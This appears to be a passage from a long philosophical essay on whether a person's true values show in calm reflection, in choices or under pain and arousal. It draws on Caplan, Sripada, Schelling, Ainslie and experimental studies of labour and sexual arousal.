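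Alexander proposed separating goals, which are preferences a person endorses, from urges, which the person would rather not have. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a man's wish to stay sober and look after his family has a strength of 100 and his urge to drink has a strength of 200, so he drinks. A drug lowers the urge to 180. Joining Alcoholics Anonymous raises the goal to 120, and therapy and a warning from his boss raise it to 150. He reads a book about choosing over time and hands over $20,000 that he will get back only if he stays sober for a year. These raise the goal to 190, and he stops drinking. Then a friend dies and he stops going to meetings. The urge rises to 200, the goal falls to 170, and he drinks again.

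This man's view of his family seems to have stayed the same while other pressures on him changed. If we judged his values by whether he drank, we would have to say instead that his family came to matter more to him than drink when he handed over the money, and less when his friend died. A gun is another pressure, and a very large one. His response to it shows that he would rather be sober than dead and that his drinking isn't a reflex, but it doesn't show how much he cares about his family.

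### Preferences about preferences

Caplan had already considered people who dislike their own preferences in *The Depression Preference*, a 2019 post on the economics site Econlib. He wrote that people born with an aversion to cilantro are able to eat it but strongly prefer not to. Similarly, many alcoholics would press a button that removed their craving. Caplan called this wish a **meta-preference**, much the same as Frankfurt's second-order desire. But he argued that, given the cravings they have, they still prefer to drink. Almost everyone wishes to be less lazy or more patient, he added, but "you still are the preferences you really have."

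His strongest example was a button that would have made gay people straight. He guessed that most gay people would have pressed it in the intolerant world of 1960. This wouldn't have shown that their attraction was a disorder or that it was foreign to them. That is a problem for anyone who takes disowning a desire as proof that it isn't really one's own, since a person may disown something central to her because her neighbours would punish her for it. Alexander granted that his distinction has an awkward consequence, since a gay man in a strict religious community might count his attraction as an urge.

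In *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences* (2022), the philosopher Chandra Sripada offers a different reply to Caplan. He starts from an assumption he calls the Law of Revealed Desire, that whatever a person does intentionally reveals her strongest motive. He argues that this fails because people also regulate their impulses, and can do so only up to a point. Someone with obsessive compulsive disorder may feel the urge to wash her hands hundreds of times a day. She can resist any one of these urges, and at gunpoint she would. But resisting is unpleasant and uses up attention she needs for other things, so she can't keep it up for months. Resisting one urge at gunpoint therefore doesn't show that she could resist them all.

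According to Sripada, people with ADHD resist distractions far more often than they give in, but distractions are so common that the few failures are enough to ruin their work. An observer who recorded only the failures would wrongly conclude that they prefer distraction.

Sripada also thinks Caplan's meta-preferences lead to a dilemma. Suppose a depressed woman goes to a clinic every week for a demanding treatment. If her strongest preference is to lie in bed, it is hard to see why she goes. If her strongest preference is to stop wanting to lie in bed, then lying in bed isn't what she most prefers. Caplan could borrow from Rothbard and say she prefers bed on Monday morning and the clinic on Tuesday afternoon, but he would then have to give up the claim that her days in bed show what she prefers overall.

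Caplan often writes as if a person either can do something or can't. Alexander, in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* (2023), imagines a demon that threatens to kill him unless he runs further than his usual five kilometres. With bigger threats he manages 7.1 kilometres, but no threat gets him to 7.2. By the gun test, he merely preferred not to run 7.1 kilometres but was unable to run 7.2, although both were difficult in the same way. It seems better to say the harder an act is to avoid, the less it reveals about the person's values. Much of Caplan's argument still holds, since many acts that people blame on their condition or mood are not especially hard to avoid.

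### Near and far

Robin Hanson's distinction between Near and Far values, which Orthonormal used against multifoliaterose, suggests another reason to distrust what people profess. It comes from construal level theory in psychology. In *Temporal Construal*, Trope and Liberman propose that the further away an event is in time, the more people think of it in terms of a few abstract features. Someone invited to a lecture next year will think about how interesting it sounds, but on the day she will think about the parking. Distance in space and social distance have similar effects. Hanson calls abstract thinking far mode and concrete thinking near mode.

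In *Beware Far Values*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that people in far mode give too much weight to basic values and too little to practical constraints. He thinks people balance the two about right when they decide what to have for lunch or whether to press the snooze button, but give basic values much more weight when they think about national policy or the distant future. He sees no good reason for the extra weight. A commenter replied that if people balanced the two well in near choices, there would be fewer addicts.

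Hanson made a separate argument about signalling, or acting to impress others, in a 2009 post called *A Tale of Two Tradeoffs*. Human minds have to make good decisions and also make a good impression on other people, who can often tell what we think. These aims conflict when acting on an admirable opinion would go against a person's interests. Opinions about remote matters seldom have practical consequences for the person who holds them, so people could have evolved to hold admirable opinions in far mode while attending to their own interests in near mode. If Hanson is right, we should expect people's abstract values to be nobler than their conduct, even when nobody is lying. He sees signalling in much of ordinary life, and suggested on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that people talk more to show off their mental tools than to exchange information.

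Multifoliaterose's refusal is a good candidate for this explanation. It was abstract and noble, and he announced it to strangers who admire generosity. But, as Alexander pointed out in his 2009 essay, people can be sincere about values that evolved to impress others. Parents' love for their children also has evolutionary causes, and it is still sincere.

One of Hanson's examples also makes it hard to dismiss far values. In *Far Idealism Puzzles*, he mentions that passengers acted selfishly on a ship that sank fast, while social ideals did more to determine who survived on one that sank slowly. He thinks this fits the theory, because people with more time think more abstractly. But if some passengers on the slow ship gave up their places in the boats, they put their ideals ahead of their own lives. Anyone who thinks that choices involving sacrifice show a person's true values must count those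 ideals among them.

### Acts that their owner disowns

Hanson expects people's deeds to be less admirable than their professed values, but Huckleberry Finn acts better than the values he professes. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has learned that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and his conscience torments him. He sets out in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says white, and afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do right.

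Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), read this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy won. He compared Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who also had a bad morality but urged his men to overcome any sympathy for their victims. Bennett concluded that people should sometimes let their sympathies correct their principles. But he identified Huck's morality with his principles, so on his reading Huck acts well by failing to live up to his own morality.

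Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder thought Huck deserves more credit than this. In *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999), they argued that an act reflects on a person to the extent that it comes from beliefs and desires that are well integrated into her whole psychology. A well-integrated belief or desire is deep and doesn't conflict with many of her other deep attitudes. "Deep" here means roughly that it is hard to dislodge and influences much of what she does. Huck's concern for Jim fits this description. He apologises for playing a cruel trick on him, and he remembers how Jim stood watch in his place so that he could sleep. When Huck lies to the men, he shows what he cares about, whatever he thinks of himself.

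Sripada similarly argues in *Self-Expression* (2016) that a person's deep self consists of what she cares about. Caring about something involves more than being moved to act for it. A mother who cares about her son also worries when he is late, wants to go on caring about him, and tends to see reasons to help him. Her act expresses her self if one of her cares motivates it, even when she believes she should be doing something else.

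These philosophers don't treat every act as revealing, so they avoid many of the problems that Caplan faces. The woman who washes her hands for the hundredth time need not care about washing. An observer who saw only what happened in the canoe could have concluded that Huck was afraid of the men or wanted company on the raft. To know that he lied out of concern for Jim, we need to know about the apology and the memories, and we know about the memories only because Huck narrates them. His words remain good evidence of what he feels, even though he is wrong about what those feelings show about him.

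The way Huck already treats Jim makes us confident that he would approve of helping Jim if he understood slavery and thought clearly. A defender of calm reflection can try to claim Huck's case too, since idealisation and conduct give the same answer. But Huck has never had that reflection, so we are inferring its result from his conduct.

On these accounts, multifoliaterose's plea for the heart transplant would probably express something he cares about deeply, since most people's wish to live is tied to nearly everything else they want. But he could also care deeply about the strangers. A single choice between the two would show which he put first, but not that he never cared about the other.

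### Commitment and false belief

Amartya Sen, in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), used the prisoner's dilemma to attack the economists' version. Two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. Each will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both will do better if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose each wants only a short sentence for himself, but both have learned never to betray a partner. Neither confesses, and an observer would wrongly infer from their behaviour that each cares about the other's sentence.

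*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you sick and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and you will feel better if you succeed. If it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment. In Sen's example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. Asked which he would have taken, the first boy says the small one. "Then what are you complaining about?" the second replies, since that is the one the first boy got. The complaint makes sense if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of a commitment to good manners while wanting the large one.

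Sen's point weakens the claim that choices show what is good for the chooser or what he would enjoy, but it does less to weaken the claim that they show his values. A boy who takes the small apple because he believes in good manners shows that manners matter to him, though an observer might wrongly conclude that he likes small apples. If anything, choices made from commitment reveal more about values, provided we know the reason for the choice.

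False beliefs are harder to accommodate. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. He could have lived with her, but it would be absurd to infer that he preferred to die. We can't tell what Romeo preferred without knowing what he believed.

People also choose differently when only the form of the choice changes. John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian, in *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), contrast revealed preferences with what they call normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They identify five conditions under which the two are more likely to differ:

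- The choice is passive, so that people can simply leave a default in place.
- The decision is complex.
- The chooser has little personal experience of the options.
- Somebody else is marketing one of the options.
- The costs and benefits come at different times.

Pensions meet several of these conditions. Most workers stay in a scheme if their employer enrols them automatically, but many never join if they have to sign up. A worker might therefore reveal a preference for saving at one firm and against saving at another, with no change in her view of old age. Beshears and his co-authors don't conclude that economists should ignore choices. They suggest, for example, requiring people to make an active decision, looking at what people choose after long experience, and asking them what they want.

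The heart patient is making a complex decision that he has never faced before, so his request isn't ideal evidence of his interests. The forum post is even weaker evidence by the same standards, because he wrote it before he was ill and wasn't choosing anything.

### A narrower defence

Johanna Thoma, in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021), replies to critics such as Hausman, who uses the example of Romeo to argue that nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing the chooser's beliefs. She accepts that economists have to say something about a person's mind, but only when they describe the options. They should describe Romeo as choosing between death and life without Juliet, because that is how he saw his options. Economists can then still treat a preference as a pattern in what a person chooses or would choose, without a further theory of the thoughts or feelings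 behind it.

This is a good defence of the economists' method. An economist who wants to predict how much tea people will buy need not decide whether they choose from habit or after deliberation. Sen's prisoners are no longer a counterexample, because if a preference is just a pattern of choice, they do prefer to stay silent. But a preference in this sense may come from greed, commitment or a craving, so we can't infer what a person values from it alone.

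The defence also gives stated values a role. To learn multifoliaterose's preference from his request for the heart, the doctor first has to know whether he thinks he is taking money from a charity, a heart from another patient, or neither. The easiest way to find out is to ask him.

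## The case that values vary with circumstances

Suppose the doctor asks, and multifoliaterose has no false beliefs about the transplant. He knows what the heart costs and remembers what he wrote on the forum, but he says that strangers' lives matter less to him now that he is dying. His own remark that his true values would be very different under torture suggests that he may have been right about his values both then and now. A defender of calm reflection would instead suspect that fear is distorting his judgement, while someone who trusts choices would say that he never cared about strangers as much as he thought. Both assume that he has one set of true values and got them wrong on one of the two occasions.

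Much of the case for this answer comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who mostly studied bargaining and conflict. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), he asked which side a bystander should take when someone wants a thing at one time and wants help avoiding it at another.

### Ahab and the hot iron

Schelling starts with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith comes to cauterise the stump with a red-hot iron. Ahab begs him not to, but three sailors hold him down, and he screams when the iron touches him. Later he shows no regret and bears the men no grudge.

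Nearly everyone thinks the sailors did the right thing. Schelling points out that until the iron touched him, Ahab knew what was about to happen and what an untreated wound would do to him. He made his request clearly, and he probably understood what was at stake better than we do. That makes it hard to explain our judgment by saying that he really wanted to live and was in no condition to say so.

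Schelling chose the scene as an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. But he wondered what his thanks would prove. If someone hurt another person to save Schelling's life, his gratitude wouldn't show that they had done right. He would also be thanking the sailors only after the pain had stopped. He imagined recovering, thanking everyone, and then learning that his other leg was infected and needed the iron too. He might then want to take back his thanks, in case people treated them as permission.

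We would have to compare an hour of extreme pain with the rest of a life to show that the calm Ahab was right. Schelling tentatively concluded that he couldn't make that comparison. Most economists think we have no way to measure one person's suffering against another person's enjoyment, and he found it no easier when both were his own. He still sided with the Ahab who wanted to live, but admitted he was taking sides. Whenever he tried to weigh the pain properly, he felt himself giving in to it, so he kept his resolve by no longer trying.

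### Moods and alternating preferences

Schelling thought that some changes in what we want create no conflict, because in each mood the person is happy to provide for the others. People like different foods at breakfast and dinner, and a man can be a warrior by day and a romantic at night. Someone who is full from breakfast can still order a sensible dinner, because she wants it to suit her evening appetite.

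Two hypothetical hotel guests both know that they will want to watch a late film. One makes sure that his room has a television so that he can watch it. The other asks for a room without one so that he can't, and would even pay extra for a room with the set disconnected. In Schelling's terms, the second guest has **alternating preferences**, because he would decide the matter differently now from how he expects to decide it when the time comes.

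By this test, the smoker who throws away her lighter has alternating preferences, and so does multifoliaterose when he wishes for a button that would commit him to declining the heart. Schelling says that torture, like truth serum or extreme privation, might bring out a self that doesn't normally appear.

### No referee

When a person's mood changes in ordinary ways, it is as if a referee looked over everything the person will want and treated each mood fairly. Schelling thought that people with alternating preferences have no such referee. They have a succession of temporary selves, at least some of which have strong views about what happens when another takes over. In a smoker, for example, the addicted self wants to smoke whenever it is in charge, while the self that worries about health wants never to smoke, no matter which self is in charge. The two can't easily bargain because they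 are never present together, and they have no agreed way to weigh one's wishes against the other's. Schelling therefore compared such a person to a small group rather than to the single consistent consumer of economics textbooks.

The calm smoker has a side in the dispute, even though she can think about both Sunday and Friday and is probably thinking more clearly than she will at the party. A fair referee would give Friday's pleasure some weight, but the calm smoker may give it none.

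Schelling acknowledged that some other writers did find a referee between a person's competing selves, and he wasn't sure whether they saw something he had missed or only used a different method. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed a way to identify the authentic self without a referee. Usually only one self plans ahead and tries to restrict the other, who thinks only about the present. The smoker throws away her lighter on Sunday, but on Friday she makes no plans to stop herself from being sensible next week. Elster took this as a reason to side with the self who plans. That is a good reason in her case, but some people plan ahead to satisfy their addictions. Schelling worried that if the law let people bind themselves, Mr Hyde might oblige Dr Jekyll to keep a supply of the drink that turns him into Mr Hyde.

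The post about changing selves on Open for Debate describes a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. It suggests that because the present self will pass on its power to decide, it should take the other selves' values into account, though it may give its own a bit more weight. This is sensible advice for someone calm who is about to push a button, but a man under torture could hardly follow it. It also doesn't identify any one self's values as the true ones.

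Schelling claimed only that people act as if they had two selves, though he wondered whether this was sometimes literally true. In an earlier essay, *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), he suggested that hypnosis, amnesia and anaesthesia show that a brain can represent more than one "person". But values could vary even if each brain held only one person. The smoker who wakes on Saturday remembers the party and has the sore throat, but she may still have cared about different things the night before.

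### Who speaks for the person in pain?

Schelling also gave a reason to distrust the general preference for judgments made when calm. He asked whether the person who sets an alarm clock fully appreciates how unpleasant it will be to get up. He thought so, but acknowledged that he wasn't in bed when he answered. "I write only when I am awake," he explained, so nobody was arguing for staying in bed. Similarly, people rarely write about torture, craving and terror while experiencing them, and multifoliaterose and his critics were no exception.

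Other people also have an interest in which self is in control, because they want their neighbours to drive carefully and keep their tempers. We may sometimes call a person's sober self the real one because we would rather live with it. Schelling imagined an inhibited man who needs drink to bring out his true self, which hates his family and enjoys frightening them. Even if Schelling believed that this was the man's true self, he would have his own reasons for helping the man stay sober.

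None of this shows that people in pain are right about what matters. Calm people can usually remember being in pain, while someone in agony can hardly think about anything else. But those memories may be poor, and we shouldn't give too much weight to the agreement of so many calm writers that being calm is valuable, because they were calm when they judged it.

Schelling's lecture also describes a patient who begs at night to die, is relieved at midday that nobody took him seriously, and begs again the next night. He may be in agony at night and forget it by day, or he may only be gloomy at night and not realise that the gloom will lift at dawn. Schelling suggested that we may be wrong to look for the authentic self here, because "both selves can be authentic." He compared them to conjoined twins who live or die together but don't share pain. If he is right, the doctors have to ask how to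 be fair to both wishes, because finding out what the patient really wants can't settle the matter.

### Interests that compete for rewards

The richest work Schelling had found on these conflicts was *Specious Reward*, a 1975 article by the psychiatrist George Ainslie. Ainslie explained why a person's preference might reverse even if only the time changes. People value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and he argued that its value falls steeply over a short delay and then levels off. A simple version of his formula divides the size of the reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose someone can have a reward of 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 13.

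| | Value of the smaller reward | Value of the larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Seen from day 0 | 50 ÷ 11 = 4.5 | 100 ÷ 14 = 7.1 |
| Seen from day 10 | 50 ÷ 1 = 50 | 100 ÷ 4 = 25 |

On day 0 she prefers to wait for the larger reward, but on day 10 she takes the smaller one. If she had discounted both rewards by the same percentage for each day of waiting, her ranking would never have changed.

In later work, Ainslie described a person as a population of competing interests. An interest consists of the habits and ways of thinking that a particular kind of reward sustains. The smoker has an interest in cigarettes because smoking still rewards her often enough, and an interest in health that rewards her more in the long run. She can serve her health only by acting before the cigarette is within reach, for example by staying away from the party. In Ainslie's account, competition between the interests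 produces what looks like a decision by the whole person, and no higher faculty decides between them.

This supports Schelling's claim that there is no referee, but gives less support to the claim that values vary. In the table, the rewards are worth 50 and 100 throughout, and only the delay changes. We could say the person always values the larger reward more, and the smaller one only looks bigger when it is near, as a nearby house can look taller than a distant tower. Delay also can't be the whole explanation, because the smoker may spend all week walking past shops that sell cigarettes, but crave one only when a friend opens a packet.

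### Preferences made on the spot

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's preferences can depend on how they are asked, even when they are calm and the choice is unimportant. In experiments they began publishing in 1971, they offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose to play the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that setting a price makes people focus more on the size of the prize, while choosing makes them focus more on the chance of winning. They concluded that people often construct a preference while answering a question, instead of reporting one they already had.

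Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a later experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler in which the effect was large. The experimenters asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and gave other students the mug first and asked whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Every student could go home with either the mug or the money, so both groups faced the same outcomes. The median valuation of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. One explanation is that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and only the sellers thought of themselves as losing a mug. Even if that is right, we still wouldn't know whether the choosers valued the mug too little or the sellers valued it too much.

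Most of the students probably had no exact value for a mug until somebody asked, since owning one for a few minutes is unlikely to have given the sellers different true values. The research therefore counts equally against the idea that a person has a single complete set of true values and the idea that every situation brings a complete set of its own.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people construct some preferences in this way, mainly when the options are unfamiliar, when they have to trade one good thing for another, or when they have to turn their feelings into numbers. Someone choosing between his own life and the lives of strangers meets at least the first two conditions. A mother who loves her son, by contrast, will say so however she is asked.

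### The rational agent inside

Many economists have responded to such findings by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to work out what people would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues, following Hausman, call this **preference purification**. For example, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who recommend "nudging" people towards better decisions, appeal to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This standard closely resembles Railton's fully informed adviser, except that economists hope to use it in policy.

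Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell. They find no evidence for such an agent. Psychologists have to explain how people choose consistently as well as why they sometimes don't, but economists who purify preferences take consistency for granted. Some theories of the mind distinguish a fast, automatic system from a slow, reflective one, but the slow system may not be the rational agent. If it evolved later and mostly helps the fast system with difficult problems, we have no reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

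Infante and colleagues illustrate the objection with a man called Joe who, like DesRoches's Joe, chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. This Joe takes whichever is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. If that knowledge doesn't settle which is better overall, he will still feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and taking it breaks no rule of reasoning. An economist who looked for Joe's preference by asking what SuperReasoner would choose might therefore find that SuperReasoner's choice also depends on the display.

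They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who pays more than she needs to doesn't show that she prefers higher bills. Her mistake is easy to identify because everyone can agree which bill is lower. There is no similar agreed standard for whether Joe should prefer cake or fruit.

The statistician Leonard Savage once tried to remove errors from his own preferences. He considered two choices, one between Gambles 1 and 2 and another between Gambles 3 and 4, and set out all four gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

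| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. But in each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so by his own theory he should ignore them. The two choices are then identical, and his answers conflict. Savage asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He decided he wouldn't, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object, but they see no reason to think this was the only correct solution. He would have been just as consistent keeping Gamble 4 and switching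 from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without assuming a rational agent inside the person. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which is about how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether her attitudes fit together. An economist who relies on structural rationality can call Savage's first answers inconsistent without claiming that a flawless reasoner inside him preferred Gamble 3 all along. This seems a good reply to the charge of bad psychology, since we also hold our beliefs to standards of logic without supposing there is a perfect logician inside us. But requiring Savage's preferences to fit together doesn't settle which one he should change. In cases like his, purification can show a person that he needs to make up his mind, but it can't reveal what he already preferred.

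### Can anyone be mistaken or weak-willed?

If true values vary with circumstances, it may seem that nobody could be wrong about their values or fail to act on them. Whatever the smoker wanted at the party would be what she valued there. She couldn't say afterwards that she had given in, only that her values are different now.

A defender of the view can avoid most of this. A person can still make mistakes within a single state. The man who drinks petrol believing it is gin is wrong about the facts, and Mark is wrong about himself although he is calm. The defender can also deny that every state comes with its own values. Schelling describes someone freezing to death in the winter woods who is drowsy, no longer feels the cold, and orders a passer-by to leave him alone. Schelling found it easy to decide whether to obey. He compared drowsy people to someone who won't get out of bed because he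 can't properly picture the consequences. In his view, such a person is his usual self with something missing. Ahab, by contrast, could picture the consequences very well.

Weakness of will is still possible if values vary with circumstances, because people can act against values they hold at the time. Many smokers light up while thinking that they shouldn't. A defender of the view that values vary can call these smokers weak-willed while denying that someone who has really stopped caring about her health for an hour is weak-willed.

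Fear can also keep a person from acting on his values. Schelling had seen a film in which a fisherman, his thumb caught in a giant clam as the tide rose, cut off the thumb with his knife. Schelling wondered whether he would have drowned before he could bring himself to do the same. Drowning would not have shown that he preferred death to losing his thumb.

The view still has a drawback. If multifoliaterose really does stop caring as much about strangers when he falls ill, and understands what he is doing, a defender can say only that his values changed, not that he betrayed his true values or finally discovered them. Most people who know him will want to say one or the other.

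### One set of values in different situations

What a person wants can change while their values stay the same. A woman who takes an umbrella on Monday and leaves it at home on Tuesday values staying dry on both days. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that their colleagues should treat people's tastes as stable and explain changes in behaviour by changes in such things as prices and incomes. Someone who applied this to Ahab might say that he always valued both his life and freedom from pain, but that staying alive came to involve too much pain.

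Schelling thought that Stigler and Becker's approach ruled out the phenomenon he was describing. Ahab could have known the day before how much the iron would hurt. If he had given that pain its full weight then and still chosen the iron, the amount of pain can't explain why he changed his mind. The woman with the umbrella has no wish to lock it up on Monday so that she can't take it on Tuesday. But the hotel guest pays extra to frustrate his later desire, so he is doing more than planning for a different situation.

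Even so, binding oneself doesn't prove that one's values will change. The smoker may throw away her lighter because she expects to be too weak to act on values she will still hold. We would learn more from how she responds at the party when someone reminds her of Sunday's promise. If she winces and smokes anyway, her values probably haven't changed. If she says the promise was silly and life is too short, perhaps they have, though she may only be making an excuse.

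We can sometimes describe the same person as having either two sets of preferences or one. When Schelling asked people about a patient who strongly wants to live at one time and strongly wants to die at another, they tended to side with the wish to live. But he noticed that some real patients seem to prefer death but are terrified of dying. Such a patient may have a single, steady preference for death and a terror of the brief event that would bring it, which would make him more like Ahab.

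One set of values seems enough to explain the torture case. The man who would accept 50 more years of torture for a short rest is desperate to escape pain, and the calm man who would refuse also wants to avoid it. The transplant case supports multifoliaterose's claim better, because he puts strangers first when healthy and himself first when dying, and he may understand the choice both times. But he probably cares about both strangers and his own life either way. Illness seems more likely to have changed which he puts first than to have given him something new to care about.

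## Does stress reveal values or distort them?

Researchers have questioned women in labour, people who were sexually aroused and people with cancer, and compared their answers with those of people who were calm or well. The three positions predict different results. If stress distorts judgement, people should disown what they chose once the stress has passed. If it reveals their true values, they should stand by the choice, perhaps with some embarrassment. If values vary with circumstances, people in each state should approve of what they choose in that state, so a woman might regret a choice once the pain has stopped, then make it again without regret when the pain returns.

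Later regret alone therefore can't show whether stress distorts values or values vary, because it fits both views. The views differ over whether the person disowned the choice at the time, as a smoker does if she winces while lighting up, but not if she laughs at the promise she made on Sunday. To tell the views apart, researchers would need to ask the same people about their choices and reasons before, during and after the stress. Hardly any have done so.

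### Women in labour

Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked a small group of women how much they wanted to avoid pain during childbirth and how much they wanted to avoid anaesthesia. He asked them roughly a month before the birth, several times during labour, and roughly a month afterwards. Before the birth and in early labour, the women tended to prefer avoiding anaesthesia. In active labour, when contractions are stronger, their preferences shifted towards avoiding pain. A month after the birth, they had shifted back.

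The change was temporary, since the women returned to their earlier ranking once the pain was over. This also gives some support to people who trust calm judgement, because the women who answered a month later had been through labour and still agreed with what they had said beforehand. They can't have held that view only because they didn't know what labour was like.

But a woman who would rather avoid anaesthesia next time need not regret having asked for it. She might think she was right both to plan a birth without it and to change the plan. Someone who thinks values vary with circumstances would expect this. Christensen-Szalanski explained the shift by the way people discount delayed outcomes, which requires no change in what the women cared about.

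A woman may also change her mind in labour for reasons that have little to do with distortion. If she feared that the anaesthetic would harm her baby and a midwife reassures her, she has learned something new. If she planned for eight hours of labour and is now in her twentieth, her situation has changed. In both cases she could care about the same things just as much as before. Only a woman who has learned nothing new and faces the labour she expected, but no longer minds about the anaesthetic, has clearly changed her view of what matters. All three women would give the same answers to the questions about pain and anaesthesia. Looking separately at women who had given birth before would help, since they would already know what the pain was like.

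### The same men, calm and aroused

New information is easier to rule out in an experiment on sexual arousal. Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, recruited 35 male students at the University of California, Berkeley, and lent them laptops to answer questions in private. In one condition the men answered while calm. In the other they masturbated while looking at erotic photographs, and the computer accepted answers only while they rated their arousal at 75% or higher. Eleven men answered only when calm, so the main comparison uses the 24 who answered in both states, at least a day apart. The men marked each answer on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"), with "possibly" in the middle.

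| Question | Average when calm | Average when aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Would you tell a woman you loved her to improve your chance of sex? | 30 | 51 |
| Would you keep trying to have sex after your date says no? | 20 | 45 |
| Would you slip a woman a drug to improve your chance of sex? | 5 | 26 |
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
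| Can a woman still get pregnant if the man withdraws? | 92 | 92 |

The aroused men knew as well as the calm men that withdrawal can fail, so forgetting about pregnancy doesn't explain why they were less willing to use condoms. Ariely and Loewenstein suggest that arousal changes how men weigh the benefits of a condom against its drawbacks. That is closer to a change in values than anything in the labour study, though it didn't last. Twelve of the men answered while calm, then aroused, then calm again, and their two sets of calm answers were statistically indistinguishable.

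Someone who thinks arousal reveals the real person could say the calm men were hiding what they were willing to do. Ariely and Loewenstein considered whether arousal had only made the men franker. They reasoned that frankness should have changed the embarrassing answers most, and found that the harmless ones changed by similar amounts. They acknowledged that they never observed the men's behaviour and couldn't tell which set of answers predicted it better. To answer a question such as "Would you keep trying?", a man has to make a forecast as well as a judgement, so his answer might change because he has become better or worse at predicting what he would do.

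In *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, Imhoff and Schmidt suggested that distraction might explain the aroused men's answers. The men had to manage three panels on a screen while masturbating, and a distracted man who clicks more or less at random will average about 50. On the questions where Ariely and Loewenstein expected arousal to raise the answers, the calm men averaged 36 and the aroused men 53. Imhoff and Schmidt therefore ran two laboratory experiments, with 84 and then 86 students of both sexes. In the first, some students listened to an erotic story through headphones and others heard someone talk about her experiences with cats. In the second, the researchers compared erotic stories with stories about ordinary social encounters. They left out the explicit questions about date rape and added questions about non-sexual behaviour that people usually restrain because others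 would disapprove.

Arousal raised the answers to the sexual questions in both experiments, among women as well as men, but had no detectable effect on answers to the non-sexual questions. This counts against both random clicking and the idea that arousal simply makes people more honest. If people had only stopped caring what others thought of them, their answers to the non-sexual questions should have changed too. Arousal seems instead to strengthen one motive that is the person's own but that she may never have wanted to put first.

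The evidence is rather fragile, though. Imhoff and Schmidt excluded 16 students from the first experiment and 19 from the second because their reported arousal didn't match their group. With everyone included, the second result is no longer statistically significant. A later thesis, *Love on the Brain*, also found that arousal affected sexual decisions, but less than in the original experiment.

Arousal may also affect decisions unrelated to sex. Ariely and Loewenstein mention that the aroused men in their study were more short-sighted and took more risks with hypothetical money. Crosby et al. (2021) describe a 2008 experiment in which people, especially men, took more risks at blackjack after seeing attractive faces. In a later experiment, both sexes played more riskily when aroused. The blackjack experiments measured what people did rather than what they said they would do, but placing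 a bet is very different from ignoring a partner's refusal.

### The gap runs both ways

Ariely and Loewenstein's calm men did not foresee how they would answer when aroused. The twelve who answered a second time while calm also did not adjust their answers in light of what they had just experienced. The economist George Loewenstein calls this a **hot-cold empathy gap**, in which people in one state underestimate how differently they would feel and choose in the other. His earlier paper *Out of Control* (1996) starts from the related puzzle that people often knowingly act against their own interests, and attributes this to visceral influences such as hunger, pain and craving.

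Calm people tend to underestimate how strongly pain or craving will move them, while people in pain tend to assume they will go on wanting what they want now. Ariely and Loewenstein cite a study in which heroin addicts on maintenance treatment said how much they would value an extra dose a week later. Those who had just received their regular dose valued it about half as highly as those still waiting for theirs. There is no reason to think the two groups would be in different conditions a week later, so at least one group must have misjudged what it would want.

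Ordinary appetites have the same effect. Hungry people are more likely than people who have just eaten to choose a high-calorie snack for a set time in the future, and they also expect to get more enjoyment from spaghetti for breakfast. Compared with people about to exercise, people who have just exercised and are warm and thirsty expect that thirst would trouble them more if they were lost without food or water.

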